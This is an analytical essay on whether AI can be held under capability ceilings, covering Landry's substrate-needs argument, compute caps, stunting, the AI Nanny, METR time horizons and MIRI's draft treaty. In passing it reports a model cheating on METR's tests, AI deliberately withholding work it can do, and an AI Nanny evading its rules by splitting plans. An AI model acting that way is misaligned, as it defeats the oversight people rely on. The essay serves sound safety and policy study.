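# Can a moderately capable AI be kept within fixed limits of capability?

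## What it means to keep an AI within a band of capability

A capability ceiling is an upper limit on what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. People who propose one usually want to keep AI that can work as an engineer, a clerk or a research assistant, but stop short of AI that could overpower the people and institutions running it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes such a ceiling in the form of hard caps on the computation that developers may use to train and run AI systems. Governments would enforce the caps through law and security features built into the chips. The philosopher Forrest Landry thinks that any such limit must fail if people keep general AI in use for long enough. In his view, machines gain influence over their own design whether or not anyone intends it, and the changes that help them persist and grow accumulate. How far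 these positions conflict depends on what has to stay under the ceiling, and for how long.

### General AI, capability and self-design

Narrow AI works in one field. Landry's examples, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, are a program that answers medical questions and a robot that works on a single factory floor. A general AI can take on almost any task a person could. Aguirre divides artificial general intelligence (AGI) into autonomy, generality and intelligence, and sees the danger in a single system that has all three at or above the level of the most capable people. A chess program is intelligent at chess but has no generality, and a chatbot that acts only when instructed has generality but little autonomy. A ceiling on capability is meant to allow moderately capable systems, which are near human level, useful across many fields, and too weak to overpower the people in charge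 of them.

Landry's circle uses a stricter definition. *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, an essay by a writer whom Landry mentored, reserves "general AI" for machinery that can maintain its own components, and would count a fully automated economy as one. That definition already contains much of the conclusion, since machinery that makes its own spare parts no longer depends on people to keep running. The AI systems that a ceiling would permit still depend on people for power, parts and design. So Landry has to show, among other things, that these dependent systems become self-sufficient even when people try to prevent it.

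Capability means what a system can accomplish when someone sets it to work, even if nobody does, just as a parked van can still have a top speed of 200 kilometres an hour. No single measure captures an AI's capability. *Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, describes a space with one dimension for every capability. A system can be strong on some dimensions and weak on others. OpenAI's o1 model, for example, answered doctoral-level questions competently but could not play noughts and crosses without mistakes. The essay also distinguishes the model from the joint system it is part of. A model gains abilities when a developer places it in software that lets it act step by step, and loses some when a monitor watches its reasoning for forbidden behaviour. Because the joint system acts on the world, a limit based only on the bare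 model may be set in the wrong place.

The band of capability is the range between a floor, below which a system cannot do the work people want it for, and a ceiling, above which it is too dangerous to run. A translation program is below its floor if fixing its errors takes longer than translating the text by hand. The band may not exist. *Bounded AI might be viable* offers its existence as a conjecture, and suggests that the systems inside it would probably be strong in some fields and weak in others, like AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A general AI near human level has fewer such weaknesses. In some fields, such as medical research (the essay's example), the skills that make a system useful are hard to separate from those that make it harmful, so the floor could be above the ceiling.

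Self-design covers any part an AI plays in producing its own next version. The extreme case is a program that rewrites itself, but writing some of the training code for a successor also counts, and so does weaker influence. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, Landry describes how a chatbot can influence its successor without anyone at the company deciding that it should: people publish articles about the chatbot's interesting answers, the developer's software collects those articles from the web, and the next version trains on them.

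### Which systems, and what kind of limit

A hospital that runs one AI on its own computers can keep that system as it is by refusing updates and disconnecting the machine from the internet, and it can switch the system off. Keeping every copy and successor under a capability ceiling is much harder, because a copy may run on a stranger's computer and a successor may come from a team that never agreed to the limit. Keeping every AI in the world under a ceiling requires action by governments, probably including most of the powerful ones.

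Proposals often slide from the easier task to the harder. One commenter on *Bounded AI might be viable* objected that convincing the leading laboratories would not be enough, since progress would continue until many other groups could build something powerful and dangerous, and one of them would. The essay's author replied that people's sense of the risks and benefits depends partly on which AI they already have, and that changing it might be possible, though not easy. Aguirre relies instead on the small number of companies that make specialised AI chips. Inspectors could work through that supply chain, with international agreements to follow for the longer term. Landry's claim has the widest scope. It covers all the machinery and every modified version of it, so keeping one system unchanged for forty years would not refute it.

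Limiting what a system can do is also different from limiting what it may do. Caps on training computation are intended to limit what it can do. Rules that a human must approve each action, or that the system may not reach the internet, limit what it may do, and someone may monitor whether it complies. *Bounded AI might be viable* points out that restrictions added after training work only if the system is too weak, in the relevant respects, to get round them. Permissions therefore depend on some limit of capability, and a developer cannot simply swap one for the other.

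### A ban on self-modification

Landry discussed this with Jim Rutt, a podcast host and former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre, on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Rutt spent much of the conversation looking for the step at which people lose control. Landry's argument, which he calls substrate-needs convergence, is that in self-sustaining machine systems, selection slowly favours whatever maintains and enlarges the hardware. The argument does not rely on a sudden leap in machine intelligence.

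Rutt proposed removing what such selection would depend on by having people agree to forbid AI systems from modifying themselves, and to forbid any growth that humans did not direct. Landry granted that this would seem to work, at least in the short term. But besides stopping programs from editing their own code, the agreement would have to block every path by which existing machines influence the design of the next ones, and those paths run through all the companies that manufacture machinery. Rutt said that nobody could eliminate that influence, especially in a capitalist economy, where owners have every reason to improve what they own. Landry replied that this supported his own argument, and when he asked whether anyone could permanently close all these paths, Rutt said no.

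Rutt later proposed a more modest version, in which people would use systems about a tenth as intelligent as a human, stay in the design process, and refuse to let the machines automate their own supply chains, so that someone could always turn them off. Landry again conceded that this would work for a time, but argued that people would be acting as a barrier in the feedback loop, and that the barrier would leak. Engineers would notice and plug some leaks, but others would open, and each would leave the machines slightly better at persisting. Competition among the people and firms using the machines would keep anyone from reversing those gains.

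Landry wins this exchange on the terms he sets, largely because they require a safety measure to close every path perfectly and permanently, which none does. Rutt said something similar in their second conversation. Engineers cannot guarantee a bridge against every earthquake and every wind, he argued, but they build it once they have reduced the risk enough. Landry answered that engineers can model how a bridge behaves under load, whereas nobody has a comparable model of an AI system. He based this partly on Rice's theorem, a mathematical result about what one program can establish about another. If he is right, a ceiling on capability might hold for a long time while the people maintaining it remain unable to say how likely it is to fail in the next year.

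Landry's own remedy is also an agreement. He told Rutt that engineering cannot stop the process and that only social coordination could, by keeping people from starting it. That means building no general AI at all, which is also the conclusion of *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of essays explaining his theory. Such a ban would face the same commercial and military pressure as Rutt's agreement and would have to last just as long. It might be easier to police, though, and no owners of general AI would be lobbying for a better model. But if coordination can prevent people from building any general AI for centuries, Landry needs a further reason why it could never keep AI within a somewhat higher limit.

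### For how long

In the first conversation, Landry estimated that people would hand their power over to self-manufacturing machinery over perhaps two or three generations, slowly enough that they wouldn't notice when they did it. At 25 to 30 years a generation, that is 50 to 90 years. In the second, he said the effects might not show within years or even decades, but would show over hundreds of years. The two figures partly describe different events, since people first drop out of running the machines and the environment then becomes hostile to living things. *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* reports his estimate that self-sufficient machinery would cause extinction across the ecosystem in under 500 years. It gives qualitative reasons, for instance that factories can reproduce hardware in days or months while humans take decades to grow up.

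So Rutt's agreement could last thirty years and achieve everything he wanted from it without contradicting Landry's claim. Suppose a ceiling's hazard rate, the chance that it fails in a given year if it has held until then, is 1 percent. The ceiling then has about a 90 percent chance of lasting ten years, 74 percent of lasting thirty, 37 percent of lasting a century and less than 1 percent of lasting five centuries. The 1 percent figure is invented, and holding it constant is a strong assumption. Enforcers might get better with practice, which would lower the rate, while Landry expects leaks to add up, which would raise it.

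The claim also comes in a version with no time limit. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* argues that the barrier between machine and living systems must stay perfect forever, because a single momentary pinhole could let a self-replicating machine "species" through. Almost any barrier will have a pinhole at some point in an unlimited future, so this version is easy to believe but not much help to a government deciding what to do this decade. A commenter on *What if alignment is not enough*, a summary of Landry's argument, suspected that the supposed proofs depended on infinite time. The reply was that the arguments assume neither infinite time nor spans so long that nobody need care. Landry's side therefore needs to show how quickly such barriers would fail, as well as that they tend to fail.

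How long a ceiling must last depends on its purpose. Aguirre leaves open the possibility that humanity will choose to build more powerful and more independent systems once it has the scientific understanding and the institutions to do so safely. A ceiling that lasted a few decades could be long enough for that, if people used the time to develop both. But it would be only a delay for someone who wants to live alongside general AI indefinitely and never let it past human control.

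### What a proposed ceiling has to pass

Rutt's agreement is a good test case for the checks because, as he stated it, it sets no limit on capability. It stops machines from directing their own growth but lets people direct as much of that growth as they like.

1. Someone can measure where systems stand. A ban on self-modification names no level of capability, so inspectors would have nothing to compare a system with. Aguirre's caps name a quantity they could count, computation, though it is only a stand-in for what a system can do.

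2. Outside progress does not carry systems over the ceiling. Human researchers find better algorithms, and users attach better tools to a model that has not changed at all. Rutt's agreement permits both. A fixed cap on computation also lets systems grow stronger as algorithms improve, unless some authority keeps lowering it.

3. The rules bar self-design or bound it. This is the check that Rutt's proposal was made for, and even here the edge is blurry. A developer can stop a program from altering itself far more easily than it can keep the program's published output away from its successor.

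4. Something counters selection. Where no system ever changes itself, buyers and armies still choose among systems, and the ones that spread become the starting point for the next round of design.

5. Someone keeps enforcing the ceiling. Rutt's proposal names no enforcer, and he himself argued that the mere threat of war pushes states to develop AI as fast as they can. Whoever takes on the job has to keep at it through changes of government, while the systems just above the line go on looking valuable to the people below it.

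## Where to set the floor and the ceiling, and how to measure them

Proposed ceilings on AI capability vary widely. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, want to hold a general AI at or below the ability of an average person. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, would allow a machine roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes, have it police the world's dangerous technologies, and keep it from quickly becoming more intelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), discusses "stunting", in which developers handicap an AI with slow hardware, a small memory or restricted data, but he doesn't specify how severe the handicap should be.

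More recent proposals describe a region of capabilities instead of a single level. The Convergence Analysis essay on bounded AI calls this the Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities and sets its upper edge by dangerous combinations of skills. Aguirre would permit any system that does not combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a "sweet spot", a stage at which AI systems can already help a great deal with safety work but cannot yet overpower people.

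| Proposal | What it limits | Means | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | Further growth of a machine already above human level | Goals that its designers program in | 200 years, renewable |
| Bostrom's stunting | Speed, memory, knowledge | Slow hardware, filtered data | No set term |
| Trazzi and Yampolskiy's artificial stupidity | Overall ability, at or below an average person's | Hardware limits, human biases, a ban on self-improvement | No set term |
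| Goldilocks zone | Dangerous combinations of skills | Restriction to one field, plus the ability to interrupt | No set term |
| Aguirre's triple intersection | Autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Compute caps, liability, regulation | Until people have the science and institutions to go further |
| Carlsmith's sweet spot | The power of the strongest systems, relative to what people can make safe | Restraint, and AI labour on safety | A stage on the way to stronger AI |

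The only number in the last column is Goertzel's, and he says he chose it for convenience of discussion.

### Copying human limits

Trazzi and Yampolskiy use estimates of the human brain's capacity to set limits on hardware. A brain has about 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and if each stores one bit, the brain holds at most around 10¹⁵ bits. Disks of that size are cheap, so they recommend a much lower limit. They use Alan Turing's figure of 10⁷ bits, a little over a megabyte, as a practical storage size for a machine that could pass for human in conversation. They call anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe, because a machine with that much storage could hold its own copy of Wikipedia.

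These figures differ by a factor of several thousand, which is too wide a range for setting a ceiling. A language model stores what it has learned as numerical weights. At one byte per weight, a limit at the top of the range, 10 gigabytes, would allow ten billion weights, enough for a useful chatbot with decent general knowledge. A limit at the bottom would permit almost nothing, since nobody has a general-purpose model that fits in a megabyte.

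Trazzi and Yampolskiy base their limits on speed on human psychology. People can hold only about seven items in mind, so the AI's short-term memory would contain two or three pointers to things in its long-term store. People need up to a tenth of a second to take in a complex image, so the AI would have a similar delay. Its decisions would slow down according to Hick's law, under which the time to choose grows with the information content of the options. For equally likely options, the information content is the logarithm of their number, so choosing among eight would add three times as much delay as choosing between two.

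Some human limits can't be applied directly to an AI. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary chip runs at two billion cycles a second. But the brain does far more in parallel, so an AI that ran at the brain's pace on an ordinary processor probably couldn't keep up with a conversation. Limiting an AI to the brain's number of operations wouldn't reliably hold it to human ability either. Estimates for the brain go up to 10¹⁷ operations a second, but the brain didn't evolve to do modern work efficiently, and a better-organised program could do more with fewer operations.

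Trazzi and Yampolskiy accept that hardware limits are not enough. They rely on Bostrom's distinction between an AI that thinks like a person but much faster, and one that thinks no faster but much better. Slow hardware prevents the first but may not prevent the second. Bostrom also describes a collective form, in which many lesser minds together outperform any single one. A limit on each machine doesn't limit how many machines someone connects.

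Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest building human biases into the AI to restrain the quality of its thinking. The planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their plans will take, is supposed to stop the AI from successfully planning a takeover. This seems weak, because people have carried out many coups despite having this bias, and it will also make the AI worse at useful planning, such as scheduling the construction of a hospital. Trazzi and Yampolskiy advise caution with the biases, and concede that it may be impossible to build a system that operates under such heavy constraints and still has general intelligence.

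### Too weak for the job

That concession applies well beyond their design. John Danaher, summarizing Bostrom's chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, presents stunting as a dilemma. If developers stunt an AI too much, they end up with one more piece of dumb software, but if they stunt it too little, it is clever enough to overcome its handicaps. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, a forum post, argues for trying anyway, since people control the computer and can always use slower processors or a smaller network. But the post grants that nobody knows how much computing power is enough, or where "above human level" turns into dangerous superintelligence.

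Whether any setting works depends on the job, because the job determines the minimum capability the AI needs. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre proposes AI as a tool for people who already have the expertise. These people supply whatever the AI lacks, so his floor is low and the range between floor and ceiling is wide. He argues that physics already has physicists, and medicine has researchers who would gain enormously from better instruments, so there is no need for a data centre full of artificial geniuses. He expects that we would lose surprisingly little by stopping short of AGI, though he acknowledges that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive.

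If the floor is low, the AI's users are exposed to anyone who ignores the ceiling. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, makes this point about capability control in general. It argues that boxing, stunting and similar methods mostly gain time before a less careful developer's unconstrained AI overtakes the constrained one. The notes add that this may be too pessimistic, because a limited AI could first help people reach a more stable situation.

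Carlsmith wants AI for roughly that purpose, but his floor is much higher. His *Can we safely automate alignment research* describes a project of using AI labour to make civilisation better at handling the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to behave as people intend. In an April 2025 talk at the AI company Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he sets an intermediate goal called an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). This is an AI that can safely do alignment research at the level of the best human experts. People would not have to hand the field over to it and could keep checking its work.

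A floor that high is uncomfortably close to the level at which an AI becomes dangerous. Alignment research overlaps with other AI research, and Bostrom's list of skills that would help an AI take control of the world includes the ability to amplify intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an earlier set of notes from the same reading group, strong skills in AI research might let a system build skills it lacks, such as social ones. A developer who wants an automated alignment researcher therefore cannot simply limit its skill at AI research, and has to rely on other measures, such as restricting what the system can access and monitoring it closely.

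Carlsmith deals with this by letting the ceiling move. In his talk he uses a deliberately simple model with one developer. The capability frontier is the most powerful system the developer has built, and the safety range is the range of capability it knows how to make safe. The frontier must stay below the top of that range. Both can rise quickly once AI systems do the research, so the developer must either raise the safety range fast enough or hold the frontier back until it is safe to go on.

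This is more flexible than a fixed cap, but harder to enforce. A regulator can check that a company has stayed under a published number. If the ceiling is instead whatever people currently know how to make safe, they have to agree on what they know. The developer usually knows the most about that, but also has the strongest reason to be optimistic. Carlsmith explains in his talk why such agreement may be hard to reach. Some research can be judged by a score, and much of the rest makes predictions that an experiment can test. But some alignment work consists of arguments that yield neither predictions nor proofs, so people can only judge them by thinking about them. He thinks people have a poor record at this, and cites his own field, philosophy, as an example.

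### The AI Nanny and its goals

In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) proposes the most demanding job of all, which is to watch over the world while people work out how to build far more intelligent AI that turns out well. He argues that a machine is needed for this because nobody can halt technological progress, small groups will be able to do more and more damage with fewer resources, and human institutions will become too slow to catch them. This "AI Nanny" would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. It would be programmed with strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence, or doing what a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would also be programmed to hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel also considers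 a version that would permanently prevent the singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence.

Goertzel wants the Nanny because, unlike a moderately capable AI, it is strong enough to overpower everyone. He caps only its growth, and safety depends on whether its goals are right from the start and whether its reluctance to improve itself would last.

Critics replied that such a machine would be at least as hard to build safely as the "Friendly AI" it was meant to postpone. Friendly AI is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for a system that keeps goals good for humanity while rewriting itself to far beyond human intelligence. In *LINK*, Althaus (2011) shared Goertzel's article on the forum LessWrong, where Vladimir Nesov argued that the Nanny looked even harder, because it faced all the usual difficulties of giving a powerful AI the right goals and also had to satisfy a specific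 wish of Goertzel's. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who could reliably program goals into a mind above human level would presumably have already solved the problem of stating human values.

Goertzel had heard this objection before and found it wholly implausible. He answered that keeping goals stable through radical self-modification raises deep philosophical and technical problems, and that nobody can remove the uncertainty in creating something massively more intelligent than oneself. Building the Nanny, by contrast, would be "merely" a very difficult, very large engineering project. He also saw no reason for the Nanny to become greedy. People are not built to pursue fixed goals rationally, and he thought the saying that power corrupts describes human psychology rather than intelligence in general.

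Goertzel's reply answers part of the objection, because holding the machine's intelligence steady removes the need for goals that survive repeated rewriting. The designers still have to state the goals correctly, which Goertzel admits is a tough problem without a perfect solution. He would also give the machine the goal of staying open to the suggestion that it has misread its goals, but he accepts that it might misread that one too.

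In the same thread under Althaus's post, jimrandomh gave examples of what could go wrong even without self-improvement. The Nanny's goals could drift as the world changes and the definitions it relies on stop fitting. The rule about majority opposition has loopholes, since the machine could split an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces or present it so that nobody objects. A machine that is open to correction could also be corrected in the wrong direction. And preparing a more intelligent successor would involve research on the kind of technology the Nanny is supposed to suppress.

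Those errors matter so much because of the surveillance and the robots. Capping a machine's intelligence adds little safety if the machine already controls the world, but could add a good deal if it is in a laboratory and has access to very little. jimrandomh came to a similar view, and thought a temporary ban on self-improvement was probably a good safeguard during development and testing, though for a much shorter period than Goertzel had in mind.

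### A region in many dimensions

A ceiling on a single intelligence score would be easy to write down, but it would let dangerous systems through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers score AI systems from 0 to 100 on hacking, medicine and persuasion. One system gets 50 on all three. Another gets 95 on hacking, 50 on medicine and 5 on persuasion, so both average 50. If hacking becomes too dangerous above 80, the second system is over the ceiling, but its average doesn't show that. If useful medical work requires 60, both systems are also below the floor.

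Bostrom's list of dangerous skills suggests some of the dimensions to test. *Superintelligence 8* lists them as amplifying intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He measures these skills relative to other agents nearby, so the safe limit on hacking rises or falls with how well people have secured their computers.

Aguirre considers just three properties, and his rule depends on how a system combines them. He regards systems with only one, such as a bot that bids in auctions, as the least problematic. Systems with two are more widely useful but riskier, and he says managing them takes major effort. He would still allow general systems at human level, and powerful "oracles" that answer questions without acting.

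The rule is clear only at the extremes, because each property comes in degrees. It also treats some things as separate that a user can combine, for instance by connecting an oracle to software that acts on its answers. Aguirre partly addresses this in *Engineering the future*, where he calls for strict limits on what developers may release publicly, since users can strip out the safety measures. He also permits composite systems that are highly general and capable as a whole, provided that no component comes close to AGI and people can monitor how the parts work together.

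According to the Convergence Analysis essay, a system's weakness is enough protection when the system is well inside the Goldilocks zone. If it is near the upper edge, or if its distance from that edge is uncertain, people must also be able to notice trouble and stop the system before the damage becomes unacceptable. The essay distinguishes harm within a system's field of work from harm outside it, and recommends tighter limits outside the field, where people have less control. For an AI that designs medicines, a failed compound is harm within the field, and tampering with the company's network is harm outside it.

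All of this assumes that developers can hold down one skill while raising another. *Superintelligence 13* asks whether the variety of an AI's skills makes stunting easier or harder, and the readers who answered disagreed. One argued that sedatives work reliably because they slow the whole mind, while stimulants throw its parts out of balance, which suggests that weakening everything is easier than weakening one part. Another thought that having more skills to adjust would make the right setting easier to find, and proposed forbidding subjects such as structured programming languages so that the AI could never rewrite itself. A third objected that grasping structure is probably essential to general intelligence, so the AI could work out the forbidden subject for itself.

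Developers can also try to keep skills apart by controlling what a model learns. The Convergence Analysis essay suggests that a model for drug research needn't know about politics or society, and that without this knowledge it would be worse at manipulating people. Bostrom considered a similar approach, an AI that sees only facts about peptide chemistry, and doubted it would work. As the IEET summary explains, a data set that looks narrow may hold clues about much else, and a strong enough mind might deduce the rest. Bostrom's doubt applies mainly to superintelligence. The separation already works well for specialised programs like AlphaFold. It is harder for a general AI near human level, which is useful largely because it can fill gaps in its own knowledge.

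### Measuring a system against the ceiling

The IEET summary describes Bostrom's closest equivalent to a gauge, the ability tripwire. Developers test the AI regularly and shut it down if it shows a new ability, improves too quickly at some skill, or comes close to a threshold. Only the threshold test needs a number for the ceiling. Bostrom thought an advanced AI might get round the tripwire in a way nobody anticipated, and developers might lose patience with a device that kept stopping their work.

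Tests are also better suited to floors than to ceilings. Passing a fair test shows that a system has the ability and so has reached its floor. A system that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found how to draw it out. Carlsmith's talk separates these two cases and adds a third, in which the AI deliberately withholds work it knows how to do. A poor result alone therefore doesn't show that a system is under its ceiling, which requires evidence that it could not do better. In *Engineering the future*, Aguirre says that a guarantee limiting what an autonomous system can do should consist of a probability and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide for other equipment on which lives depend.

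One of the best-known measures of general ability is the time horizon, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the AI on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to the time each task takes people. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the AI spends.

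A ceiling on this measure would be looser than it sounds. The fitted curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. Take a system exactly at a ceiling of 16 hours, with an invented k of 0.7. It would still complete about 35 percent of tasks that take a person a 40-hour week. Someone who can recognise a correct result could run it five times and get one about 88 percent of the time, if the attempts are independent. They usually aren't, since a model tends to fail repeatedly at the same things, so 88 percent is too high. But repeated attempts do take a system beyond its official horizon.

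In June 2026 METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. METR called none of the three estimates robust. Suppose a regulator had set the ceiling at 16 hours, the point above which METR had said in May that its tasks no longer gave reliable measurements. The model would pass at 11.3 hours, but 71 hours is more than four times the limit and 270 hours nearly seventeen times. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four doublings.

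The floor and the ceiling call for different scoring methods, so a single method required in advance by the regulator would not suit both. For the floor, cheating should count as failure, because a company that gets back a faked result for a twelve-hour job still needs the job done. For the ceiling, cheating is closer to success, because finding a way round a restriction is one of the abilities the ceiling is there to limit. Counting cheating as success can only lengthen the measured horizon, so the regulator should use the lowest figure for the floor and the highest for the ceiling. With a floor of twelve hours and a ceiling of sixteen, GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest figure would fall below the floor and its highest would exceed the ceiling.

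## How capability rises without self-design

An AI system's capability can rise past a fixed limit even if the AI plays no part in designing its successor. A developer can freeze a model's weights when inspectors approve them, but users can still make the system around the model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question, giving it a better memory, connecting it to tools, or running a thousand copies at once. The model's owner can also train it a little further, and somebody elsewhere can train a new model that matches it at a fraction of the cost.

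### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and they score higher if they use few actions compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that shows it each new position, carries out the move it chooses and controls how much of the past it can see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with the other, both published on the same day.

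The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. The higher one came from a harness that used OpenAI's memory features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress the history when it grew long. The two runs used different reasoning settings, but that explains little of the gap, since at the maximum setting the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 98.6 percent with OpenAI's features. With reasoning switched off, it still scored 96.7 percent with OpenAI's features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points higher than the standard harness's score at maximum reasoning.

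OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old record instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

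OpenAI's view is that these models had the ability all along and the standard harness hid it. ARC Prize says the standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the other shows how well each does with the features its maker designed for it. For a capability ceiling, the higher score is what matters. If an inspector had set the ceiling at 70 percent and used only the standard harness, Astra would have passed the inspection, even though it could solve nearly everything in a harness that OpenAI's customers can reproduce.

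It is less clear how far gains of this size carry over to other work. The games are closed and deterministic, and a player who forgets what a lever did forty moves ago is at a serious disadvantage. Better memory should help much less with a single question that fits on one page. Newer models also account for much of the progress. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7, so about 55 points of the rise from 7.8 to 99.9 came from the new model and 37 from the new harness.

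Under a rule on memory and harnesses, inspectors would have to approve the model and its software together, and treat a change in either as a new system. That could work if a company runs the model on its own servers, but it can't work if anyone can download the weights and write a better harness. Inspectors would have to test a downloadable model against a lower limit, to leave a margin for software that doesn't exist yet.

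### More computation, more tools, more copies

Astra's score also rose with longer reasoning, from 17.5 percent at the low setting to 62.7 percent at the maximum in the standard harness. But with no reasoning at all it scored 35.2 percent, twice as much as at the low setting. The low setting also cost more than the maximum, $38,166 against $26,098, perhaps because a player that has understood a game wastes fewer moves. So limiting spending would have been a poor way to limit capability here.

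A rule could fix the reasoning setting instead. But a user limited to short answers can still split a hard problem into steps and feed each answer into the next question. To prevent that, the rule has to limit the total computation used for a job, and someone has to monitor how the chips are used. Barnett (2026) suggests in *The Closing Window* that governments may need such monitoring if running models for longer can make them dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. He adds that reaching dangerous capability this way may take a large cluster of chips, in which case governments would only have to monitor large clusters.

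ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness that let it write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat, a model of how the patrols move, and a check of its predictions against what happened. A list of approved tools isn't enough if one of them runs code, because the system can then write tools that aren't on the list. A rule on tools would also have to limit what the system may run and what it may reach.

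Once a model is trained, its operator can run many copies of it. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes only a few. If each copy needed eight chips, an invented figure, the smaller of those training clusters could run 1,250 copies as soon as training ended. How much the extra copies add depends on whether the work can be divided. A thousand copies can search a thousand programs for security flaws at the same time, but if a tenth of a job has to be done one step after another, no number of copies can finish it more than ten times faster. Controlling this would require limiting how many chips one operator can use and detecting operators who spread their work over several accounts.

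### Further training

After a model has learned from a large amount of text, developers usually train it further on worked examples or reward it for correct answers. This post-training changes the weights, so it breaks a strict freeze, but it can be very small compared with the original training run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of how much it helps. One study found that a single post-training technique usually improved a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training computation would have. Another estimated that teaching early models to reason produced a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests.

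Such a change would barely count toward a limit on the total computation in a model. Suppose a company used 10²⁵ operations to train a model and a customer uses 10²² more to improve it. The total rises by only 0.1 percent, but the model could improve as much as it would have if the company had made its training run several times larger. A rule therefore needs a separate limit on later training that applies to everyone who holds the weights.

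### The cap in MIRI's draft agreement

The last route is to train a new model, and governments would probably use a training-compute cap to close it. The cap limits how many arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) a developer may use to train one model. Aguirre's proposal includes such caps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, gives a more detailed version in a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a ban on post-training above 10²³ FLOP. A later version of the paper, published under the same title in conference proceedings in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis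 and colleagues, 2026), still includes the warning that advances in AI methods could weaken the agreement.

The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. The H100 is a widely used AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 running at full speed would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, and real training runs are slower. The two limits therefore work together fairly well at first, since a small unmonitored cluster can't reach the banned level quickly.

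Developers have already trained many models with more compute than the cap would allow. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's summary cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. The agreement would let people keep running these models, and its limits on training don't restrict adding harnesses, tools or extra copies. The practical limit on capability would therefore be whatever people could get out of the best model that existed when the ban began.

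New training runs under the cap also produce more capable models as researchers find more efficient methods. Effective compute is the computation in a run multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method achieves with 10²⁴ FLOP what an old one needed 3 × 10²⁴ to achieve, a run at the cap has three times as much effective compute as before. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an earlier proposal for a moratorium enforced through computing power, had already conceded that a fixed threshold might become unworkable as advanced models got smaller and cheaper.

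### How long a fixed cap lasts

Suppose the cap sits a factor of 100 in effective compute below the level at which models become dangerous, and efficiency grows by a factor g each year. After T years a run at the cap is worth gᵀ times what it was worth at the start. The cap stops working when gᵀ reaches 100, so

T = ln(100) / ln(g)

The answer depends heavily on g, and researchers disagree about it by a factor of 20.

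In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 tests of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a little under a threefold reduction each year. Their interval of 5 to 14 months is equivalent to a yearly reduction by a factor of about 1.8 to 5.3. A later post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, the research organisation where several of them worked, gives a much wider range of 1.5 to 64 for that study after an update to the data.

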